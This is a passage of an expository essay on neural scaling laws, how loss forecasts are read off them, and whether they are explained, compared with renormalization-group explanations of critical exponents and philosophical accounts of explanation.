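# What neural scaling laws explain, and how far they support forecasts of AI capabilities

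## What neural scaling laws say and how a forecast is read off them

Neural scaling laws are empirical patterns in how a neural network's prediction error falls as developers enlarge the network, train it on more data or use more computation. The error follows a smooth curve that, over wide ranges, is close to a power law, meaning that multiplying the resource by a fixed factor multiplies the error by another fixed factor. AI companies use these curves to divide up a training budget and to estimate how good a large model will be before they train it. People also use them to argue about when AI systems will reach particular abilities, some of them dangerous. How well the curves support those arguments depends partly on whether something explains them or they are only good fits to past measurements, which is still unsettled.

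### Loss, resources and power laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. Its loss is its average error per token on held-out data, which is text its developers kept out of training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. This error is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

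The loss falls as three resources increase: parameters, training data and compute. N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens used in training. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For a dense transformer, the common design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND.

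With X for any of these resources, a scaling law has the form

L = E + A / X^α

E is the irreducible loss, the value that loss approaches as the model and dataset grow. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable; most half-finished sentences can end in many ways. Only the excess loss, L − E, follows the power law. The coefficient A sets the height of the excess-loss curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. On log-log axes the curve is a straight line, and α is its steepness. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in the resource cuts the excess loss by about half.

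### How the laws came to light

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) took datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, cut each into subsets that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model for each subset. The work used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Most existing theory predicted 0.5 or 1, and the team said it could not explain the exponents it found. Better architectures reduced the error but did not change the exponent. The power law held only in the middle of the range. With very little data, a model did no better than guessing, and with enough data, the error should level off at a floor.

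Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, studied transformers trained on web text, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. At a fixed parameter count, varying the depth and width over a wide range changed the loss by only a few percent. Their formulas included no minimum loss, though they noted that the curves must flatten before reaching zero. They also noted that the coefficients depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. This is a reason to start with the exponents when trying to explain the laws.

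Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. To test this conclusion, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens.

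### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs has become a standard form:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the entropy of natural text, which is the loss an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite number of tokens for a finite number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), so N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. Dividing A and B by these values gives penalties of about 0.083 for parameters and 0.163 for data. The same calculation for Gopher shows how much the reallocation from parameters to data lowered the predicted loss.

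| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.03 nats, but its missing tokens raise it by 0.09. By this formula, even Chinchilla was somewhat too large for its compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues put the optimum at 40 billion parameters by this method and nearer 70 billion by their others.

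*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants do not fit the data adequately. The constants are also specific to one tokenizer and one body of text, so they serve here only as a worked example.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a small model that is cheap to run, and train it on far more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

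### What an exponent costs

When a scaling exponent is small, reducing the loss takes a large increase in resources. Zhao and Ren (2026) invert the curve in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* to show that halving the excess loss requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/α). With the Chinchilla exponents, halving the parameter term takes 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 11.9 times the tokens. Halving both terms takes about 91 times the compute, the product of these two factors.

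That agrees with a general result in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens and one always splits it in the best way, the excess loss is itself a power law in compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). Here that comes to 0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the excess, and a second halving costs another factor of 91, or some 8,300 in all. The bill is also very sensitive to the exponent: at 0.17 a halving would take 59 times the compute, and at 0.14 it would take 141 times. (The 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues is not comparable, because without a floor in the formula it describes the whole loss and not the excess.)

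### From small runs to a forecast

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate the loss of a model that takes a lot of compute to train from the losses of models that take less. The procedure is the same in any field, and *Predict before you train* (2026), a particle-physics study, shows every step.

The researchers first fixed the architecture, dataset and training method. They then trained small models at ten compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, varying the model size within each. At each of 136 combinations of budget and size, they tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. A badly tuned small model has a loss above the true curve, which skews the slope of the fitted curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey which found that published scaling estimates are hard to reproduce and that those from small models are unreliable.

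Next they fitted the formula's floor, coefficients and exponents to the 136 points, and used it to predict the loss of five larger models from their parameter and token counts. They then trained the five models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any point in the fit, and measured their loss. The predictions were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most.

The floor is hard to estimate because no one observes it directly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in it distorts the exponent. Suppose that three pilot runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 2.49, 2.25 and 2.08, and that the true floor is 1.69. An analyst who puts the floor at 1.50 can draw a power law through the smallest and largest runs that misses the middle one by only 0.01, which is easily mistaken for noise. Yet the exponent comes out at 0.11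 instead of 0.15, and at 300 times the compute of the largest run the forecast is about 0.05 nats too low, as much as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the table. Uncertainty in the exponent also makes the forecast less reliable, and Zhao and Ren show that the error band widens with distance from the pilot runs. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* judges a law by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale where someone has a decision to make, not by the elegance of its formula.

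Forecasts for language models have passed this test too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made the forecast shortly after the run began, and reported a close match. Delphi, a suite of models from the Marin project, is a more recent and more open case. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of these models, the project registered its forecast in advance for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was accurate to within 0.2 percent.

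Stating an error as a percentage of total loss makes a forecast look somewhat better, because most of the total is the floor. With the Chinchilla numbers, an error of 0.2 percent is 0.004 nats, or 1.6 percent of the excess over the floor. That is still a good result, because a 300-fold increase in compute would lower the loss from about 2.28 to 1.94 on the same numbers, and the error is roughly a hundredth of that change.

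### Four different forecasts

All of these successful forecasts were of the loss of a larger model of the same kind. People often confuse this with forecasting the loss of a different kind of model, a model's score on a task, or the date a capability arrives.

A fitted curve describes only the training recipe and data that produced it. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that scaling laws in their standard form apply only to the training distribution, the mix of text the models learned from. Changes of recipe can matter even more. In September 2026 the company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that models trained with its new recipe matched the loss of the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight system, with about 50 times less compute. Nobody could have predicted this from DeepSeek's curve. The factor was 48 on private code, 21 on mathematics papers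 and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems, so no single conversion factor covers the difference. Some forecasting across recipes and datasets is still possible. If Hestness and colleagues were right that a better architecture shifts the curve without changing its slope, a few runs of a new design would be enough to locate its curve. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* also found that shifted power laws link losses on different datasets, and that in some settings they predict better than a curve fitted to one dataset alone.

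The Chinchilla formula predicts loss, not scores on tasks. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher had scored 60.0. A forecaster could not have derived that 7.6-point gain from the drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 nats alone. Chinchilla also did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent to Gopher's 37. The Delphi team therefore needed a second fitted step. It first extrapolated a smooth quantity, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer, and then converted this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. marin-community explains that below about 10^21 FLOPs, accuracy stays near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve steadily. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would see no trend to extend, which is one reason why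 some abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

Forecasting a date takes further assumptions, because scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to time. If the largest training runs doubled in compute every year, the 91-fold increase that halves the excess loss would take six and a half years; if they tripled, it would take about four. A forecaster must also guess how fast training recipes will improve and what loss or score corresponds to the capability in question. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score at later dates, and their forecasts averaged 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023. Chinchilla beat the 2023 figure in March 2022. It had the same compute budget as Gopher and outscored it mostly because it divided that budget better between parameters and data. A scaling curve for the old recipe could not have shown that gain.

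*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists neural scaling laws among simple empirical laws, alongside those of Kepler, Boyle and Planck. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately long before Newton derived them from gravity. Newton's derivation also showed where Kepler's laws would fail, for instance when one planet pulls on another. Scaling laws have a good record of predicting the loss of larger models of the same kind, but a fitted power law does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. It is less clear whether that record gives any reason to trust a forecast about a new kind of model, a task score or a date.

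## Universality in physics and when it counts as an explanation

By the middle of the twentieth century, physicists had measured power laws whose exponents recurred across unrelated materials, but their theories predicted the wrong values. The renormalization group, the method that eventually explained these exponents, is the obvious precedent for explaining neural scaling laws, and it also shows how much a successful explanation can leave out.

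### One exponent, many materials

When a sealed vessel holds a suitable amount of water, heating it makes the liquid expand and the steam above it become denser. At water's critical point, about 647 K (374 °C), their densities become equal and the boundary between liquid and steam disappears. Carbon dioxide has a critical point at about 304 K (31 °C).

Just below the critical temperature, T_c, the gap between the two densities follows a power law:

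density gap ≈ coefficient × (1 − T/T_c)^β

β is a critical exponent, unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula. It is about 0.326 for both water and carbon dioxide, so halving the distance to the critical temperature narrows the gap by about 20 percent in each.

Some magnets behave the same way. In a uniaxial magnet, each atom's magnetic moment points either up or down along one axis. At low temperatures most moments point the same way, so the material is magnetized. Above a critical temperature, equal numbers point up and down. As the magnet warms towards that temperature, its magnetization falls to zero with an exponent of about 0.326. The density gap and the magnetization are both order parameters, quantities that are zero on one side of a transition and nonzero on the other.

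Mean-field theory, the older approach to such transitions, treats each molecule or atom as if it responded only to the average of all the others. It gives an exponent of 1/2, so halving the distance to T_c should narrow the gap by 29 percent. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of several simple fluids, scaling each fluid's data by its own critical values, and the points fell close to a single curve with an exponent of about 1/3. The law was accurate, but nobody could derive its exponent until the 1970s.

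Physicists call this sharing of exponents universality, and systems that share the same exponents form a universality class. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, points out that fluids and magnets in the same class may have nothing else in common, either in their chemistry or in their behaviour away from the critical point. There are surprisingly few classes. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, explains that a system's class depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. For example, β is exactly 1/8 for a two-dimensional uniaxial magnet and about 0.37 for a three-dimensional magnet whose moments can point in any direction.

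### A worked case: adding random numbers

The renormalization group is a method for finding which details of a system still matter at larger and larger scales. It repeatedly alternates coarse-graining, which blurs out the finest details, with rescaling, which restores the original scale so that the blurred system can be compared with the one before it. The simplest case is the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent random numbers follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve almost regardless of how the individual numbers are distributed. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, and Ott (2023), in *A note on the renormalization group approach to the Central Limit Theorem*, derive the theorem by renormalization.

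We can start with a large supply of independent random numbers from the same distribution, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2. This leaves half as many numbers, which follow a new distribution. After ten rounds of this, each remaining number combines 1,024 of the originals. Ott describes the summing as coarse-graining, because the two numbers can't be recovered from their sum, and the division by √2 as rescaling, which keeps the spread from growing.

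We can track how the distribution changes through its cumulants, a sequence of numbers that summarize its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, which measures spread. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a Gaussian. In a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero.

When two independent numbers are added, their cumulants add too, so each sum doubles all of them. Dividing a number by √2 divides its nth cumulant by (√2)^n. One full round therefore multiplies the nth cumulant by

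2 / (√2)^n = 2^(1 − n/2)

The table shows how two very different distributions change over the rounds. One is an exponential waiting time with an average of 1, such as the time until the next radioactive decay. The other is a coin toss scored as +1 or −1.

| Cumulant | Factor per round | Waiting time at start | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Coin at start | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
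| First (mean) | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth (tails) | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.006 | −2 | −0.002 |

The mean grows with each round, the variance stays the same and everything else shrinks. If we first subtract the mean from the waiting times, the two distributions are almost indistinguishable after ten rounds, and both are close to a Gaussian with a variance of 1. Another round leaves that Gaussian exactly as it was, so it is a fixed point of the procedure.

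*Critical exponents for Gaussian fixed point of renormalization* (2009) calls a parameter relevant if its factor is greater than 1, irrelevant if less than 1, and marginal if equal to 1. By the factors in the table, the mean of the original distribution is relevant, so any nonzero mean carries the distribution away from the fixed point. Lopsidedness and heavier tails are irrelevant, however large they are at the start. The variance is marginal, so there is a Gaussian fixed point for every variance, and the procedure cannot be used to predict the variance of a given set of numbers. All the distributions that end at a Gaussian form one universality class.

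Jona-Lasinio derives the same factors by starting with the Gaussian, distorting it slightly and calculating how one round changes each kind of distortion. Physicists usually use this method because, in harder problems, they have no exact rule like the one for cumulants and can only work near a fixed point.

The fading details still determine how quickly the sums approach the Gaussian, as *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) notes. The third cumulant fades most slowly, shrinking by a factor of √2 each time the number of terms, N, doubles. For the waiting times it equals 2/√N, a power law whose exponent of 1/2 follows from the procedure without any fitting. Another lopsided distribution might give 5/√N, with the same exponent and a different coefficient. For the coin, which is symmetric, the third cumulant is zero and the fourth fades most slowly, falling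 as 1/N. Ott proves that, by a suitable measure, the distance to the Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for any distribution with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a finite third moment.

The theorem fails for distributions whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. If the chance of a value larger than x falls as x^(−a), with a less than 2, dividing by √2 is too weak to keep the spread constant, and the right divisor is 2^(1/a). Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) show in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that with this divisor the fixed points are a different family of curves, the Lévy stable laws. One of them is the Cauchy distribution, for which a equals 1 and the divisor is 2. The average of two Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as either of them, so averaging a thousand does not improve precision.

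The class also depends on whether one adds the numbers or takes the largest. In *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, Amir (2019) applies nearly the same procedure to the largest of many random numbers as to their sum, and finds three other classes.

### From random numbers to a critical point

Each atom in a magnet tends to align with its neighbours, so the atoms are not independent. Far above the critical temperature, distant atoms hardly affect each other, so the total magnetization of a large block still obeys the central limit theorem. At the critical temperature, atoms influence each other across the whole material, and the theorem fails. Jona-Lasinio notes that one can characterize a critical point by its deviations from the central limit theorem.

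The procedure is broadly the same. We replace each small block of neighbouring atoms with a single averaged atom, shrink the picture until the spacing is what it was before, and repeat. The distance from the critical temperature T_c is relevant, as the mean was for random numbers. A magnet slightly above T_c therefore looks hotter after every step, and only a magnet at exactly T_c goes to the fixed point.

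Exponents come from how fast the relevant details grow. Let t be the small distance from the critical temperature and ξ the correlation length, roughly the size of the largest patches of aligned atoms. Suppose that one step halves every length and multiplies t by λ. A magnet at distance λt must then have patches half as large as one at distance t:

ξ(λt) = ξ(t) / 2

The power law ξ ∝ t^(−ν), with ν = ln 2 / ln λ, satisfies this condition. For the class that includes water and uniaxial magnets, λ is very close to 3, so ν is about 0.63. The calculation doesn't include the material's chemistry, because chemistry affected only the irrelevant details, which had faded by the time the system came near the fixed point.

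Jona-Lasinio works through a model of a magnet that is simple enough to solve on paper. Atoms interact in pairs, pairs interact within groups of four, those groups interact within groups of eight, and so on. A constant c, between 1 and 2, sets how slowly the coupling weakens as the blocks grow. If the magnetic moments of single atoms follow a Gaussian with a variance of 1, the critical temperature is 1/(1/c − 1/2) in the model's units, which is 6 when c is 1.5 and 18 when c is 1.8. In both cases, the fluctuations of a large block grow in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical temperature, so the exponent is 1. Doubling the variance doubles the critical temperature but does not change the exponent.

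But some changes do affect the exponent. Each step multiplies a fourth-order distortion of the Gaussian by 2/c². If c is above √2, this factor is less than 1 and the distortion fades. If c is below √2, the distortion grows, and almost every magnet of this type goes to a new fixed point that is not Gaussian and has different exponents. So the model's solution shows which changes affect the exponent and which affect only the critical temperature.

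### What the method leaves to measurement

The renormalization group has been extremely successful at calculating exponents for real materials. *Critical Probability Distributions of the order parameter at two loops I* (2025) lists this among the method's greatest achievements, along with calculating amplitude ratios. An amplitude is the coefficient of a critical power law. Amplitudes differ from material to material, but some ratios between them are the same throughout a universality class. One such ratio compares how strongly a magnet responds to an external field at temperatures equally far above and below T_c.

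The fixed point does not determine water's critical temperature, 647 K, because that temperature depends on the forces between water molecules, which the blurring removes. An engineer who knows that a new fluid belongs to the same class as water can predict the slope of its density curve on log-log axes, but still has to measure its critical temperature and the curve's height. Similarly, a universality theory of neural scaling laws would presumably supply the exponents, while developers would still need pilot runs to find the coefficients and the floor.

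Textbook summaries also tend to overstate how complete the physics is. Franklin distinguishes two versions of the method. The real-space version, which averages blocks of atoms, calculates exponents for one representative model of each class. He thinks this version assumes universality instead of explaining it, because it takes for granted that the other members of the class behave like the representative. The field-theoretic version starts from a more general formula for the energy, adds terms that represent the differences between materials, and shows that these terms are irrelevant near the critical point. He accepts this as an explanation, with the reservation that physicists cannot in practice write down the terms that distinguish one real fluid from another. They do have good theoretical grounds for thinking that any such terms would be irrelevant, and experiments support this.

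Researchers have also begun to apply the renormalization group to neural networks, for example in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025). Philosophers disagree about what makes the method an explanation in physics, and whether it could explain neural scaling laws depends on the answer.

### Accurate laws and explanatory laws

Guggenheim's curve is a phenomenological law, which describes a regularity accurately without explaining what produces it. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that such laws come closest to the truth about real situations. In her view, fundamental laws do the explaining but are strictly true only in simplified models, so laws that explain more tend to describe real situations less accurately. For example, mean-field theory explains why a fluid has a critical point but gives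 the wrong exponent, while Guggenheim found nearly the right exponent but could not explain it.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a more practical test, which is whether an account shows what would have happened if things had been different. A fitted curve does this only for changes in the variable it was fitted against. It gives the density gap at an untried temperature, just as a scaling law gives the loss at a larger compute budget. But Guggenheim could not have used his curve to work out the exponent for a two-dimensional film.

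Franklin uses Woodward's idea to separate two questions that are easily confused. A derivation for one fluid fully answers why that fluid has its exponent, but separate derivations for many systems do not answer why they all have the same one. He imagines a traveller who finds that families all over a country put the youngest child to sleep with the head lower than the feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that it keeps the head cool, and a third that it stops the smell of dinner from waking the child. Even if each reason were true, the traveller would still not know why all the families do it. A good answer has to identify something the cases share and show that it is enough to produce the common behaviour.

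Neural scaling laws raise both questions. One is why Hestness and colleagues found a particular exponent for translation. The other is why translation, image classification and speech recognition all give power laws. A theory could answer one of these well without helping to answer the other.

### Minimal models and Lange's objections

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice based their account of explanation on the irrelevance of details. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a crude model of a flowing liquid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few rules. No real liquid looks like this, but when the model's behaviour is averaged over many particles, it reproduces the parabolic profile of water flowing through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

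Batterman and Rice think the usual view, that a model explains because it shares important features with its target, is incomplete. It leaves open why those features are necessary, why all the other differences are irrelevant and why such different systems share the features. To answer these questions, they apply a renormalization transformation to a large space of possible systems and find which ones end at the same fixed point. Those systems form the universality class. The procedure also shows that real fluids and the lattice gas share three relevant features: local interactions, conservation of quantities such as momentum, and certain symmetries. They say the model is explanatory because there is "a story about why large classes of features are irrelevant".

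Marc Lange raised three objections in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015). First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to one class, then the fluid should equally explain the model, but physicists don't explain models by citing fluids. Second, ending at the same fixed point is a feature that the systems share, so the account risks becoming the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, an explanation does not have to explain its premises. If some symmetry accounts for a fluid's behaviour, it does so even when nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

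Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. He argues that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain, which is why so many different systems behave alike rather than why one fluid behaves as it does. The renormalization argument explains why the toy model and the river show the same pattern, but neither of the two explains the other. McKenna also thinks that the extra questions must be answered. Until someone has shown that the omitted details are irrelevant, the match between a hexagonal grid and real water could be a coincidence, and an engineer would not know how far to rely on it.

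This reply seems right about the omitted details but less convincing about the premises. Newton's derivation of the planets' orbits counts as an explanation even though he declined to say what caused gravity. Similarly, a theory that derives a network's exponent from some statistical property of its training text can explain the exponent even if nobody knows why human writing has that property. But the theory would face a serious objection if it ignored the network's architecture without a reason why architecture should not matter.

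### Causes, mathematics and molecules

A related dispute is whether renormalization explains in the ordinary way, by citing causes. Batterman argued that it does not, because causal explanations give the details of a mechanism and renormalization discards them. Reutlinger agrees with the conclusion but rejects this argument, because many causal explanations also leave out detail. An economist, for example, can explain a rise in price without mentioning the physiology of the buyers.

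Reutlinger's own argument starts from an example of Lange's. A father fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. The situation involves causes, such as his wish to be fair, but the explanation is arithmetical. Reutlinger considers renormalization similar. The formula for a fluid's energy contains causal information about how its molecules interact. But the steps that show why two fluids share an exponent, the transformation and the convergence on a fixed point, are mathematical operations that relate one description of a fluid to another. Descriptions are not events, and one does not come before another in time, so these relations are not causal in the everyday sense.

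Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, asks whether the explanation is independent of molecular physics. Batterman had stressed that a fixed point requires an infinite correlation length, which no real vessel of water has. If the infinity were essential, nobody could build the explanation up from finite collections of molecules. Franklin replies that the infinity is a mathematical approximation. The argument only needs the fluid to look alike over a wide range of scales, and molecular physics explains why it does. At the critical point, the molecules have just enough energy to overcome the bonds that hold a liquid together. Turning liquid into gas no longer takes extra energy and the fluid becomes extremely compressible, so nothing limits how far a bubble can expand. Bubbles of every size form, and in some transparent fluids they scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. Each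 large bubble contains so many molecules that the shape of a single molecule hardly matters. Franklin admits that this argument is qualitative and that precise models of bubble growth do not yet extend to the critical point.

The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can be mathematical in form and still depend on facts about molecules. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, also defend the reduction of renormalization explanations to lower-level physics. In judging a theory of scaling laws, it matters little whether we call it causal. Franklin's molecular account matters more, because it shows when the shared behaviour will end. The differences between fluids are irrelevant only while large bubbles dominate. Further from the critical point, the bubbles shrink and the fluids start to behave differently.

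### Four criteria of explanation

These arguments suggest four criteria for judging whether someone has explained a scaling law or only described it. The explanation of critical exponents meets all four reasonably well, so the standard is demanding but can be met. An account can meet some of the criteria and fail others.

1. The exponent is derived from quantities that someone can measure independently of the curve. Physicists calculate 0.326 from the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and they can establish both without looking at any density data. A theory with a free constant, which its author adjusts until the right exponent comes out, has only given the exponent another name.

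2. The account shows why differing details do not matter. It is not enough to observe that two systems have the same exponent, or to leave their differences out of the model. The central limit theorem meets this criterion in the clearest possible way, because one can calculate how much of the original lopsidedness is left after every round.

3. The account gives the range over which the law holds. For a fluid, the power law ends on one side where the bubbles become small and on the other where they become as large as the vessel. For sums of random numbers, it fails if the variance is infinite. This criterion matters most to a forecaster. A fitted curve has support only as far as its last data point, whereas a theory that identifies what would end the trend gives some reason to rely on it beyond that point, or a warning not to.

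4. The account gives correct answers about interventions. It should predict which changes to a system will alter the exponent, which will alter only the coefficient and which will do nothing, and experiments should bear the predictions out. Replacing water with carbon dioxide moves the critical temperature by more than 300 degrees and leaves the exponent where it was. Thinning a uniaxial magnet to a single layer of atoms should lower the exponent from 0.326 to 1/8, and experimenters have measured values close to that in iron films one atom thick.

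## The view that scaling laws are descriptive fits

Nobody has yet explained neural scaling laws as well as physicists have explained critical exponents. Simon and colleagues write that we "still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent. They add that no framework can reliably predict the exponents from the dataset and the architecture in realistic settings.

Researchers can keep looking for an explanation of scaling laws, or they can treat a scaling law as only a compact summary of measurements. In *Origins and Design of Neural Scaling Laws*, Sarkar recommends thinking of a scaling law as "a measurement protocol plus a functional family". On this view, an exponent partly reflects how researchers trained their models, counted parameters and fitted the curve.

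### Laws that came before their explanations

Simon and colleagues list Boyle's law, along with Kepler's laws, among the regularities that scientists found first and explained later. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. People could use this law long before physicists accepted the kinetic theory, which derives it from the motion of molecules. The theory also showed that the law would fail in a strongly compressed gas, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them begin to matter.

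Simon and colleagues find this history encouraging. They think loss is so predictable that a simple explanation probably exists. But their list contains only laws that someone later explained, and some accurate laws were never explained and later failed. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n for the distances of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. It predicted a planet at 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. It also predicted one at 2.8, where astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801. The next prediction was 38.8, but Neptune is at about 30. Astronomers never agreed on a mechanism behind the formula, and they could not have foreseen its failure from its two earlier successes.

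### Two values for one exponent

The clearest evidence that scaling exponents depend on procedure comes from the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. Both teams asked which model size, N, gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, C, and both found a power law:

best N ∝ C^a

Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues at 0.50. Under the first estimate, the best use of a thousand times more compute is to train a model with 155 times the parameters on 6.5 times the tokens. Under the second, it is to use about 32 times as many of each.

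Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, credit two 2024 studies, by Pearce and Song and by Porian and colleagues, with explaining most of this gap. The causes were how the teams counted compute and set the learning-rate schedule and batch size. Each of these choices can distort results for small models more than for large ones, which changes the slope of the line.

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which give each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, out of their count of model size. Sarkar explains that this made their trend cleaner. The effect on the exponent is easiest to see with three transformers that share a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each four times as wide and deep as the one before.

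| Width | Layers | Embedding parameters | Other parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 6.4 million | 0.4 million | 6.8 million |
| 512 | 8 | 26 million | 25 million | 51 million |
| 2,048 | 32 | 102 million | 1,611 million | 1,713 million |

Suppose Hoffmann and colleagues are right that the best number of tokens grows in proportion to total parameters. Between the first model and the second, both grow 7.5-fold, so the exponent is 0.50. But the non-embedding parameters grow 64-fold. A researcher who uses only these to measure model size and calculate compute finds that compute grows about 480-fold (64 × 7.5) and gets an exponent of 0.67. Between the second model and the third, where embeddings matter less, the same calculation gives 0.54. For the very smallest models, it approaches 0.75. Kaplan and colleagues included models with as few as 768 non-embedding parameters, so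 their way of counting would have raised the exponent.

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, which they call warmup, and lower it towards the end. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer training steps, so a warmup of fixed length takes up more of its run. At small budgets this makes larger models look worse than they are, so the estimate of the best model size is too low. At large budgets the warmup is negligible and the estimate is about right. The fitted line of best size against compute is therefore too steep.

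Batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments, can have the same effect. A batch size that suits a long run gives a short run too few adjustments, which again hurts the larger models most at small budgets. Zhao and Ren derive the conditions under which holding settings fixed across scales raises the exponent.

The fitted exponent depends on which finished training runs are included. Using a reconstruction of the Chinchilla data, Zhao and Ren fitted a power law to the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters and got an exponent of 0.67, close to Kaplan and colleagues' value. Leaving out the 16 runs with losses above 3.15 lowered it to 0.56, and fitting a more flexible formula to the remaining runs lowered it to 0.53. A fit to low-loss runs of all sizes gave 0.48.

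The three fits to smaller models predicted the losses of 23 larger models with average errors of 1.9, 1.3 and 0.8 percent. All three are fairly accurate, though 1.9 percent of the total loss is a considerable share of the excess loss. An analyst can therefore predict loss reasonably well with an exponent that would lead to a poor choice of model size.

### The Chinchilla constants revised

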